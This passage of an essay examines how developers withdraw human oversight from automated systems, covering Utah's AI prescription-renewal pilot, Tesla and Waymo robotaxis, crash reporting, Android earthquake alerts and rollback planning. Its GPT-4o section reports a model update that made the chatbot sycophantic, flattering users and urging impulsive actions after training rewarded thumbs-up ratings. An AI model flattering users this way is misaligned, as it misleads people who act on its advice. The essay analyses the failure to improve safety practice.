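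A patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. The software compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing data. If the software classifies a renewal as appropriate, it can order another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreed list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances.

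Some human checks remain after the reviewing physician is removed. The software must pass a case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if information conflicts, if the case is too complex or outside the guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

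| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the software's decisions | Upper limit on serious errors if none has occurred so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | Depends on the size of the sample |

The limits in the last column come from the rule of three and treat each patient as one independent case. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to health it learns of.

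The published contract lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often the physician and the software agree, but gives no value that the software has to reach. The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before it gets lighter monitoring. The parties may have agreed on a number for Doctronic without publishing it.

Another clause may weaken the check. The licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the software solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but a physician whose licence is at less risk when she relies on the software has less reason to read the file closely. The office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched",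 which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise.

### Evidence from a different task

Before the pilot, Doctronic presented the state with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study.

Even if the results are right, they concern a different task. An urgent-care patient describes a new complaint and needs a diagnosis. A patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets usually has a diagnosis already, and the danger is that something has changed since her last visit that she hasn't noticed or mentioned. The office recognises this difference in its memorandum, calling chronic disease management the setting in which a patient's history over time matters most. The 500 cases suggest that the software can hold a medical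 conversation and apply guidelines, but they can't show how often it would renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking.

### Whether 250 means patients or prescriptions

Published descriptions of the first phase differ on whether its original threshold was 250 patients or 250 prescriptions. The signed agreement and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary that first appeared in JAMA Health Forum, both refer to the first 250 patients, while the office's FAQ describes the threshold as 250 prescriptions in total. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

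Requiring 250 renewals for each drug group, instead of 250 in total, is a clear improvement. If 4% of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, the state would have had ten such cases, and ten cases without an error rule out only error rates above 26%. With 250 error-free cases in each group, the state can rule out error rates above 1.2% for every group. The FAQ doesn't specify whether the groups are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, but if they are, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

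The old wording would also have yielded less evidence than it appeared to, because the 250 patients it counted included those whose cases the software escalated. At the escalation rate seen so far, 250 patients with one request each would include only about 180 recommended renewals. If none of those 180 had a serious error, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.7%.

Some weaknesses remain. A class can contain very different drugs. The blood thinner class, for example, includes aspirin, so it could reach 250 prescriptions with few for the riskier drugs. The prescriptions are also not all independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that many patients return almost at once for a second or third drug. If the software has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same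 mistake on all three. Finally, a count of filled prescriptions measures only volume. Renewals that the physician refuses never reach the pharmacy, so the state has to look at them separately.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

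Some accounts give the agreement rate as 97% instead of 91%. As Fierce Healthcare explains, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommended, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended, the first physician wanted more information, and the second agreed with the software | 43 |
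| Recommended, but neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated, and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better guide to what a single careful physician would do. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. A second reader of the 655 he had approved would probably have questioned some of them too. For its newer pilots, in which software prescribes a first treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement. If Doctronic had to meet the same standard, it would fail with 91% and pass with 97%, so the state should settle which figure counts before it considers the next phase.

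Physicians also disagree with one another, so even perfect software would not reach 100% agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed among themselves. This is a good sign for routine judgement, but it is weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors. If physicians question one program nine times in 100 over harmless matters, and another eight times over harmless matters and once over a potentially fatal one, both programs have an agreement rate of 91%.

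The severity of the disagreements therefore matters more than their number. About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company supplied the risk ratings using a published scale. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The press accounts give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

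The reviewing physician also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Suppose a patient who takes metformin for diabetes has developed kidney disease, which can make the drug dangerous, and doesn't mention it. Her dispensing record looks normal, so the software recommends renewal and the physician agrees. The case counts as a success because the agreement rate can't detect an error that the software and the physician both make for the same reason.

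A full medical record might have revealed the kidney disease. The office considered requiring access to one, but in May it recommended that Doctronic only encourage access or offer a free video appointment, and record why patients decline. It noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists in most states may already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. These are fair reasons not to turn patients away. The state could still obtain full records for, say, 200 consenting patients after the decision and count how often the missing information would have changed the decision.

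### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking it to suspend the pilot. They complained that the state had told the board about the agreement only after the fact. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the physician has to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works.

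The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and of the state's AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also listed the software's checks and limits, and invited the board to review the data with them.

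The reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, provided that the physicians review carefully. It doesn't justify starting the second phase, because that phase removes the review on which the reply relies. In that sense, the board's objection was early, and it will be much stronger when the state decides whether to exempt a group of drugs from prior review.

The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. Criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards has changed the pilot. The office removed from it flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate. In its May memorandum, the office also proposed stricter rules for several other drugs. For example, before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any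 "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician's visit at about day 90.

These proposals contradict the memorandum's assurance elsewhere that the drug list already excludes medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But they are a sensible way to withdraw a human check, because they keep a physician involved in the renewals where an error would do the most harm. The pilot will have worked well if the software can soon renew antihistamines alone but in two years still needs a physician to renew blood thinners.

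### After prior review ends

As far as public records show, Doctronic's software hasn't yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's approval. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement ran until October 2026, and the office's FAQ doesn't mention a move to the second phase or an extension. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office expects companies to publish the current phase, the date of each phase change, and the results that triggered it. If Doctronic does this, outsiders can check whether the evidence came before the decision to change phases.

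In the second phase, a physician will still review every renewal, but only afterwards. This intermediate step has no good equivalent in driving. If a physician discovers the next morning that a patient shouldn't have received a cholesterol drug, the physician can phone the patient, and one extra tablet will rarely have done any harm. A wrong dose of a blood thinner leaves less time to correct the mistake. The contract sets no deadline for these reviews, and the state said in its reply to the board that they take place "soon after" the prescription. A fixed deadline for each group of drugs would make clear how much protection the reviews still provide.

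The contract requires a review of every case in the second phase, which covers 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare says Doctronic checks only 10% of them. If the company reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate in that phase would be 3%, compared with 0.3% for a full review.

Even a full review can't rule out considerable harm. If all 1,250 cases, including those from the first phase, are clean, they support an upper limit of 0.24% on the rate of serious errors. If Doctronic later renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, that limit would allow up to 24 serious errors a year, compared with up to 120 based on the first phase alone. The true number may be far lower, but nobody could yet promise that. Some patients would also benefit because they would otherwise have run out of medicine.

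The third phase's monthly samples are too small to find rare errors quickly. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes serious errors in 0.24% of them, or about 29 a year. A 5% sample has an 11% chance of including at least one such error in a given month, and a 10% sample has a 21% chance. Doctronic could make better use of the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin E.

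The software may also change when the physician's check is withdrawn. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. Those cases are borderline, so errors are probably more common among them. Suppose the software makes serious errors in 0.2% of the 720 renewals it now recommends per 1,000 requests, and would make them in 3% of the 87 it escalates overcautiously. If it approved these as well, the expected number of serious errors would rise from 1.4 to about 4. The evidence from the cautious version wouldn't cover the new one, so the affected drugs should return to prior review after such a change. The state says it isn't in a hurry to make the software less cautious.

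Michelle Mello, a health law scholar cited by TechTarget, warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first faced. She also found the contract unclear on who is responsible for injuries. At the time, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. A company that expects to pay for its software's mistakes has a stronger reason to keep the physician's check until the evidence is good.

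Utah's rules for a more recent pilot are stricter in some respects. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels for mild or moderate acne, including to patients who have never used them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review before prescriptions are issued for 100 patients, then daily review after they are issued for 500, and then weekly samples. According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Having two reviewers would let the state estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Besides 95% agreement, the software must have "zero missed hard stops", meaning it has never prescribed where a fixed rule forbids it, for example to a pregnant patient. This combination is better than a single agreement rate because it tolerates some differences of opinion but no clear violations.

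### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla removed its human check faster than Utah did and gave outsiders less evidence to judge the decision by. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin to invited riders on 22 June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat. This "safety monitor" could stop the car but could not easily reach the steering wheel or pedals. This was already a partial withdrawal of the human check, because a monitor who can only stop the car can do little when it needs to swerve or speed up.

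On 22 January 2026, seven months after the launch, Tesla began giving some rides with no monitor in the car. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company would start with a few such cars among a larger number with monitors, then increase their share. This method is sound because it limits exposure at first and lets the company compare both kinds of car on the same streets in the same weather. The comparison would be fairest if Tesla chose at random each day which cars went without a monitor, instead of sending those cars on the easiest routes.

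The published mileage was small for a decision of this kind. Tesla said on an earnings call in October 2025 that the Austin cars had covered more than 250,000 miles. Even if nobody had been hurt in 250,000 miles, the upper limit on the rate of injury crashes, by the rule of three, would be 12 per million miles, about eight times the human rate that IIHS found in four urban areas. That limit would apply to the car and the monitor together, and if monitors prevented half of the injury crashes, the limit for the car alone would be 24 per million miles.

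By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, all from the period with monitors. It is hard to judge whether that is many, because federal rules require reports of even minor contacts and others may have been entirely at fault in some of the crashes. Descriptions of the crashes would have helped, but Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold them as confidential business information.

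The most useful evidence would have been a count of the times a monitor stopped a car, with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Waymo published this kind of analysis for its supervised driving around Phoenix, but Tesla had released nothing comparable when it began to remove the monitors. Tesla may have had convincing internal data, including data from billions of miles driven by customers using related software. But those customers sat behind the wheel, so their crash record also depends on how well they supervised the software.

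Utah has published how often its physicians question the software, though for few cases, while Tesla published its miles but not how often its monitors intervened. A developer who wants outsiders to accept the removal of a human check should first publish both how much the system has been used and how often people intervened. After removing the check, it should report unsupervised miles and crashes separately from supervised ones, because a large number of supervised miles could hide a bad start in a combined total.

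## Collecting feedback and reading it correctly

Once humans no longer check the system's actions, nobody is there to notice and record each mistake. The developer must rely on reports from users and outsiders and on the system's own records. These sources all have gaps, so a developer can collect a million responses and still not learn of the product's worst fault.

| Channel | Failures it catches | Failures it misses | Who is missing |
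|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and short surveys | Behaviour that annoys people or is plainly useless | Harm that users don't notice, or that comes from something they like | People who don't answer, people the system failed to reach, non-users |
| Written reports from users | Faults nobody expected, often with the circumstances | Faults that users blame on themselves | People with no time or no hope of a reply, the badly injured |
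| Automatic logs | Frequent, measurable events | Whatever the system didn't perceive or nobody programmed it to record | People outside the sensors' range, users who are offline |
| Expert testers | Subtle or new kinds of wrong behaviour, before release | Rare faults, beginners' misunderstandings | Ordinary users |
| Complaints from non-users | Danger and nuisance to people outside the product | Faults that outsiders can't see or can't trace to the product | People who don't know where to complain |
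| Mandatory incident reports | Serious accidents, including ones a company would rather keep quiet | Near misses, accidents the company never hears about | People whom the system endangered but didn't hit |

Automatic logs look complete, so their gaps are easy to forget. Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so searching its logs for close encounters with pedestrians would not have found the crash that killed her. Leading indicators such as hard braking have the same weakness, since a car doesn't brake for a cyclist it hasn't detected.

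### Crash reports that the law requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, requires American companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For self-driving vehicles, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

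The order's best feature is its broad definition of "notice". The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears an allegation of a crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. A company therefore can't put off a report by investigating slowly. The drawback is that some early reports are incomplete or wrong.

A company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, cars with driver assistance are mostly privately owned, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on customer reports and learns of 30. The second would look about three times safer in the published figures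 only because it collected less information.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive, so the counts are not crash rates. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects reports of about 5,400 crashes of self-driving vehicles a year and 3,700 involving driver assistance. It declined to require mileage or near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies, and called the order "an early-warning mechanism". Those omissions are sensible for an agency that wants to know which crashes to investigate, but a developer needs a lower threshold for its own records, because a car that stops ten centimetres from a child would not appear in the federal data.

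### Complaints from people outside the car

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall over the fault. Its recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so federal crash reports would not have revealed the problem. Passengers could easily have missed it too, or seen no reason to complain about a faster trip. But schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

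Robotaxis can also do harm without touching anyone. In July 2026 NHTSA said that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The head of the agency spoke of a "clear pattern" (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A patient who reaches hospital four minutes late because a robotaxi was in the way doesn't count as a crash victim and may never learn what caused the delay. The ambulance crew knows, but is too busy with the emergency to file a complaint with the company.

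Developers should ask the fire service, schools and road crews in each area every month about any incidents. If the fire service checks its records and finds none, that is evidence, whereas developers can conclude almost nothing from not having received a call.

### From a report to a regression test

A report makes the product safer only if someone acts on it. Developers usually do this in a loop, which for the school bus fault would go roughly like this:

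1. In triage, staff rank the report by the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. Nobody was hurt, but the next child might be, so the report goes to the top of the list.
2. Engineers look for the cause in the car's recordings. They also search for similar events that nobody reported, since 25 reports may represent many more violations.
3. They turn the event into a new test case, with variations such as a bus on the far side of the road or a stop arm hidden behind a van.
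4. They fix the fault and run the new test along with all the old ones. From then on it is a regression test, meaning one that they repeat on every later version to check that the fault hasn't come back.
5. They check on the road whether the reports stop.

The test case has to reproduce the actual fault. Waymo's cars had often slowed or stopped before they drove past the bus, so the faulty software would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped. The test would have to continue until the bus switched off its lights.

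The fifth step matters because fixes often fail. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by November 2025, but most of the reported school bus incidents happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and an authority to act on it, and American schools close for much of the summer. It would be better to count how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they illegally passed. If the old software illegally passed one in 500, then by the rule of three Waymo would need 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new software does better. Waymo could count encounters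 in its own recordings, but it should compare them with the schools' records in case the software failed to recognise some of the buses.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Users can also like a fault. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT doesn't drive a car or write prescriptions, but people act on its advice. A medical assistant that learned from patients' ratings could go wrong in the same way, because a patient who wants to stop taking a drug will probably give a higher rating to an assistant that agrees.

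OpenAI released the update over two days, from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the evidence before the launch was good. The model did well on offline evaluations, in which staff run it on prepared questions without users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before,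 but nobody explicitly named it as a problem in these tests, and none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers and launched despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to raise. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

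For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.58. Raising their share to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.68, and training then makes the model more likely to flatter.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If training teaches a model to please raters, good ratings afterwards show that the training worked but are weak evidence that the advice is sound. Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose flattery raises approval from 80% to 82% in 998 ordinary conversations but encourages users to do something dangerous in two others. Even if both users gave a thumbs-down, average approval would still rise.

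Testers' unease about an update is a good reason for OpenAI to take measurements, though not always a reason to hold the update back. "Slightly off" is vague, and OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts how many earlier updates had made testers uneasy and turned out fine. Staff could have written 200 messages in which someone describes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions approved of it, which might have taken a day or two. OpenAI could also have given the update to 1% of users first. That is about five million people a week, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

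OpenAI announced several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy becomes one of the things that staff measure before a release.
- Staff give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
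- Staff will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change is the most valuable, because it settles in advance what happens when testers' opinions conflict with the numbers. The alpha phase should produce more detailed comments, but volunteers who enjoy new versions may also enjoy being flattered. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with users who tire of praise, but not with those who stay happy for years with an adviser who always agrees with them. The developer therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

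### Earthquake alerts on Android phones

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones to detect an earthquake's first, weaker waves. A server estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and warns people before the stronger waves reach them. Phones show a "Be Aware" notification for weak shaking and a "Take Action" alert for moderate or stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is silenced.

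Google released its Android earthquake alert system country by country. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that alerts based on the phones' own detections began in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021 and reached 98 countries by the end of 2023. Turkey joined in June 2021. Releasing in stages limits how many people a false alarm can frighten and shows how the system performs on different phones and networks. It provides little evidence about the most dangerous earthquakes, because they are rare everywhere. A developer could add dozens of countries without a magnitude 7.8 earthquake occurring under inhabited land in any of them, so evidence about such earthquakes has to come from simulation.

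The published results look excellent. In a paper in *Science*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Google sent alerts for those of magnitude 4.5 or more, which came to about 60 earthquakes and 18 million alerts a month. Timmer (2025), in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, puts the false alarms at three out of about 1,300 events. (Sixty a month for three years would be 2,160, so the monthly figure presumably describes the system after it had spread to most of the countries.)

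Each alert comes with a short survey, and 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents called the alerts "very helpful", as did 79% of those who felt no shaking. 84% said they would trust the system more next time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*. But only 36% of respondents in the *Science* paper had received the alert before the shaking, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards. Many people evidently appreciated a warning that came too late to help them take cover, so their approval is a poor measure of how well the alerts protect people.

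The survey also excludes the people whom the system failed most badly, those who never received an alert, because only recipients get the questions. Few recipients reply. Google had sent 790 million alerts by July 2025 and received about one answer for every 530 alerts.

### The earthquakes of February 2023

Two major earthquakes struck south-east Turkey on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 55,000 people. The first, of magnitude 7.8, came at 04:17, when most people were asleep and only a Take Action alert would have woken them. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Because magnitude is logarithmic, that estimate implied less than a 20,000th of the earthquake's actual energy. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, and about half a million people received the quieter Be Aware alert. For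 the second earthquake, later that day, it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts.

Ten million people could have received the stronger alert for the first earthquake, some of them up to 35 seconds before the shaking. At the overall response rate, the 469 alerts would have produced about one survey answer, and none from the ten million people who should have been woken. A count of detections doesn't reveal the failure either, because the *Science* paper includes the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in its range of detected earthquakes, which runs from magnitude 1.9 to 7.8.

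BBC reporters found the problem after spending months in the affected towns looking for someone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. They had initially wanted to show how well the technology worked, but they found nobody who had received one. Google told them in 2023 that the system had "performed well". The full figures came out more than two years after the earthquakes, a delay that Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines criticised. Seismologists publish maps of the shaking soon after a large earthquake, so Google could have found the failure much sooner by comparing the number of alerts in its own records with the number it should have sent.

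Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again. The revised system produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The simulation shows that phones could have supplied enough data for a proper warning. It is weaker evidence about how the system will perform in the next earthquake, because the engineers had already studied this one. Uber's claim about its revised software after the Tempe crash has the same limitation.

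### A later test near Istanbul

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara tested the system again on 23 April 2025. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), all at Google, reported in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. In July 2025, however, Google had put the number of alerts at over 11 million.

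| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision of the Be Aware alerts | 99% |
| Residents of the shaken area who could have received a Be Aware alert in time | 90% |
| Survey respondents who found the alert extremely or somewhat useful | 92% |
| Survey respondents who said it came before the shaking | 50.5% |
| People exposed to moderate or stronger shaking who could have received a Take Action alert | About 1%, all after that shaking had begun |

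The last row shows that the Take Action alert, meant for people in the most danger, missed some of them, although the first three rows make the system look almost perfect. The system's final magnitude estimate, 6.04, was far closer than in 2023, but the area it marked for Take Action alerts was still too small. Most of the people it missed had already received a Be Aware alert, which was enough to get their attention at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues point out that at night those notifications would mostly have failed to wake people. They deserve credit for publishing this result along with the favourable ones.

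The 67,056 survey answers came from the roughly 0.4% of alerted users who chose to respond. If people who found the alert useful were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share who found it useful would be 79% instead of 92%. The survey can't show whether they were, or whether alerts caused or prevented injuries. At least 359 people in Istanbul were hurt, mostly because of panic, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't measure panic. About 21% of the responses about what people did were "drop, cover and hold on", which suggests that many reacted sensibly, but people who were injured had less reason to answer the survey.

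Social media reached some of the people missing from the survey. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, collected 511 posts from the platform X that contained the words "Android Deprem" ("deprem" is Turkish for earthquake). Of the 35 posts critical of the system, four were complaints that the warning was too short, and the other 31 came from people who had expected an alert and received none. The posts are also a biased sample, since most people don't post about their phone after an earthquake, and not everyone who does uses those two words. They show that some people were missed, but they can't show how common this was.

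Wang and colleagues used an AI model to extract details from the posts, then checked part of its work by hand. Most of the alerts it had classified as arriving after the shaking had never arrived. This error is serious because late and missing alerts have different causes. A developer who uses AI to sort thousands of complaints should have people read a sample in full, especially complaints that something didn't happen.

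### Planning feedback for the ice-warning app

The developers of the hypothetical ice-warning app could easily read their feedback too favourably. Suppose 95% of the 5,000 cyclists in the public beta like it. They may like it because it is nearly always silent and lets them ride faster, but this could also get them hurt. Like the agreement rate of Utah's physicians, a high approval rate can hide rare, dangerous errors. The developers should therefore ask about events, such as "Did you slip this week, and had the app warned you?", before they ask for opinions.

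The developers also need to hear from people who don't write in. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 riders fall on ice that the app missed, and five of them report it. If staff phone 200 riders chosen at random, they have an 80% chance of reaching at least one who fell. They should draw the names from everyone who ever installed the app, because injured riders may have deleted it. The local hospital can supply the number of cycling injuries on icy days, and the town council can collect complaints from motorists who had to brake.

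Finally, suppose an early tester says she has stopped looking at the road since she got the app. This is only one opinion, and the app's hit rate on icy stretches may be excellent. The developers should decide beforehand that such warnings go to a named person. Before the app can pass the next gate, that person has to test the warning or explain in writing why no test is needed. In this case, the developers could film 20 cyclists with and without the app and count how often the cyclists look down at the road surface. If there is no difference, the release can go ahead. If the cyclists look down half as often with the app, the test has revealed a danger that neither the ratings nor the hit rate would have shown.

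## Pausing, rolling back and reporting

When feedback reveals a danger in a system that people are already using, the developer may have only hours to act. Before opening a stage, the developer should therefore decide which results will stop it, who can order the stop, how to return to an earlier version, and what to tell the authorities.

### What to prepare

A stop rule for serious harm can set its threshold at a single event. A leading indicator that occurs often needs a higher threshold, or random variation will trigger the rule repeatedly. If a fleet normally brakes hard 20 times a week, a rule that stops the stage at 25 would give a false alarm about one week in six, and staff would soon learn to overrule it. A threshold of 32 would give a false alarm about once in 120 weeks and would still catch a doubling of the rate within a week about nine times in ten.

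A named person should be on duty at all hours with the authority to halt the service without calling a meeting. Somebody may be injured if the service keeps running when it should have been halted, which is worse than losing some hours of business to a mistaken halt. The decision to resume is less urgent, so a committee can make it.

That person also needs more than one way to halt the fleet. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to drive the car out of the way. Officials said the delay did no significant harm, but a developer who stopped a whole fleet in place could block hundreds of streets. In the usual halt, cars should refuse new riders, finish their current trips and park. They should stop immediately only if a fault makes it more dangerous to keep driving than to stay put.

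*Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI sensibly recommends that the system revert automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure that staff have defined in advance, and that people decide what to do about any other failure. The developer should rehearse the rollback, because the old version may no longer work with newer sensors or maps, and it brings back whatever faults the new one had fixed. A rehearsal also shows how long a rollback takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o.

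Rolling back an application doesn't undo everything it has already done. If a prescribing program has renewed the wrong drug for 60 patients, they will still have the wrong tablets after the developer restores the old version. The developer needs a record of which version handled each case, so that staff can phone those patients the same day.

### Giving an update to a small share of users

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few users first. If an update has a fault that affects one trip in 10,000, and the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, releasing it to the whole fleet at once would affect about 10 trips a day.

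| Share of trips with the update | Trips a day | Times a day the fleet meets the fault | Time until a 95% chance of having met it | Further cases if staff take two days to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 days | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 | 3 days | 2 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours | 20 |

It takes about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault, whatever the share. With a small share, fewer people encounter the fault between the first case and the halt. That period can be long if nobody was hurt and the report sits in a queue.

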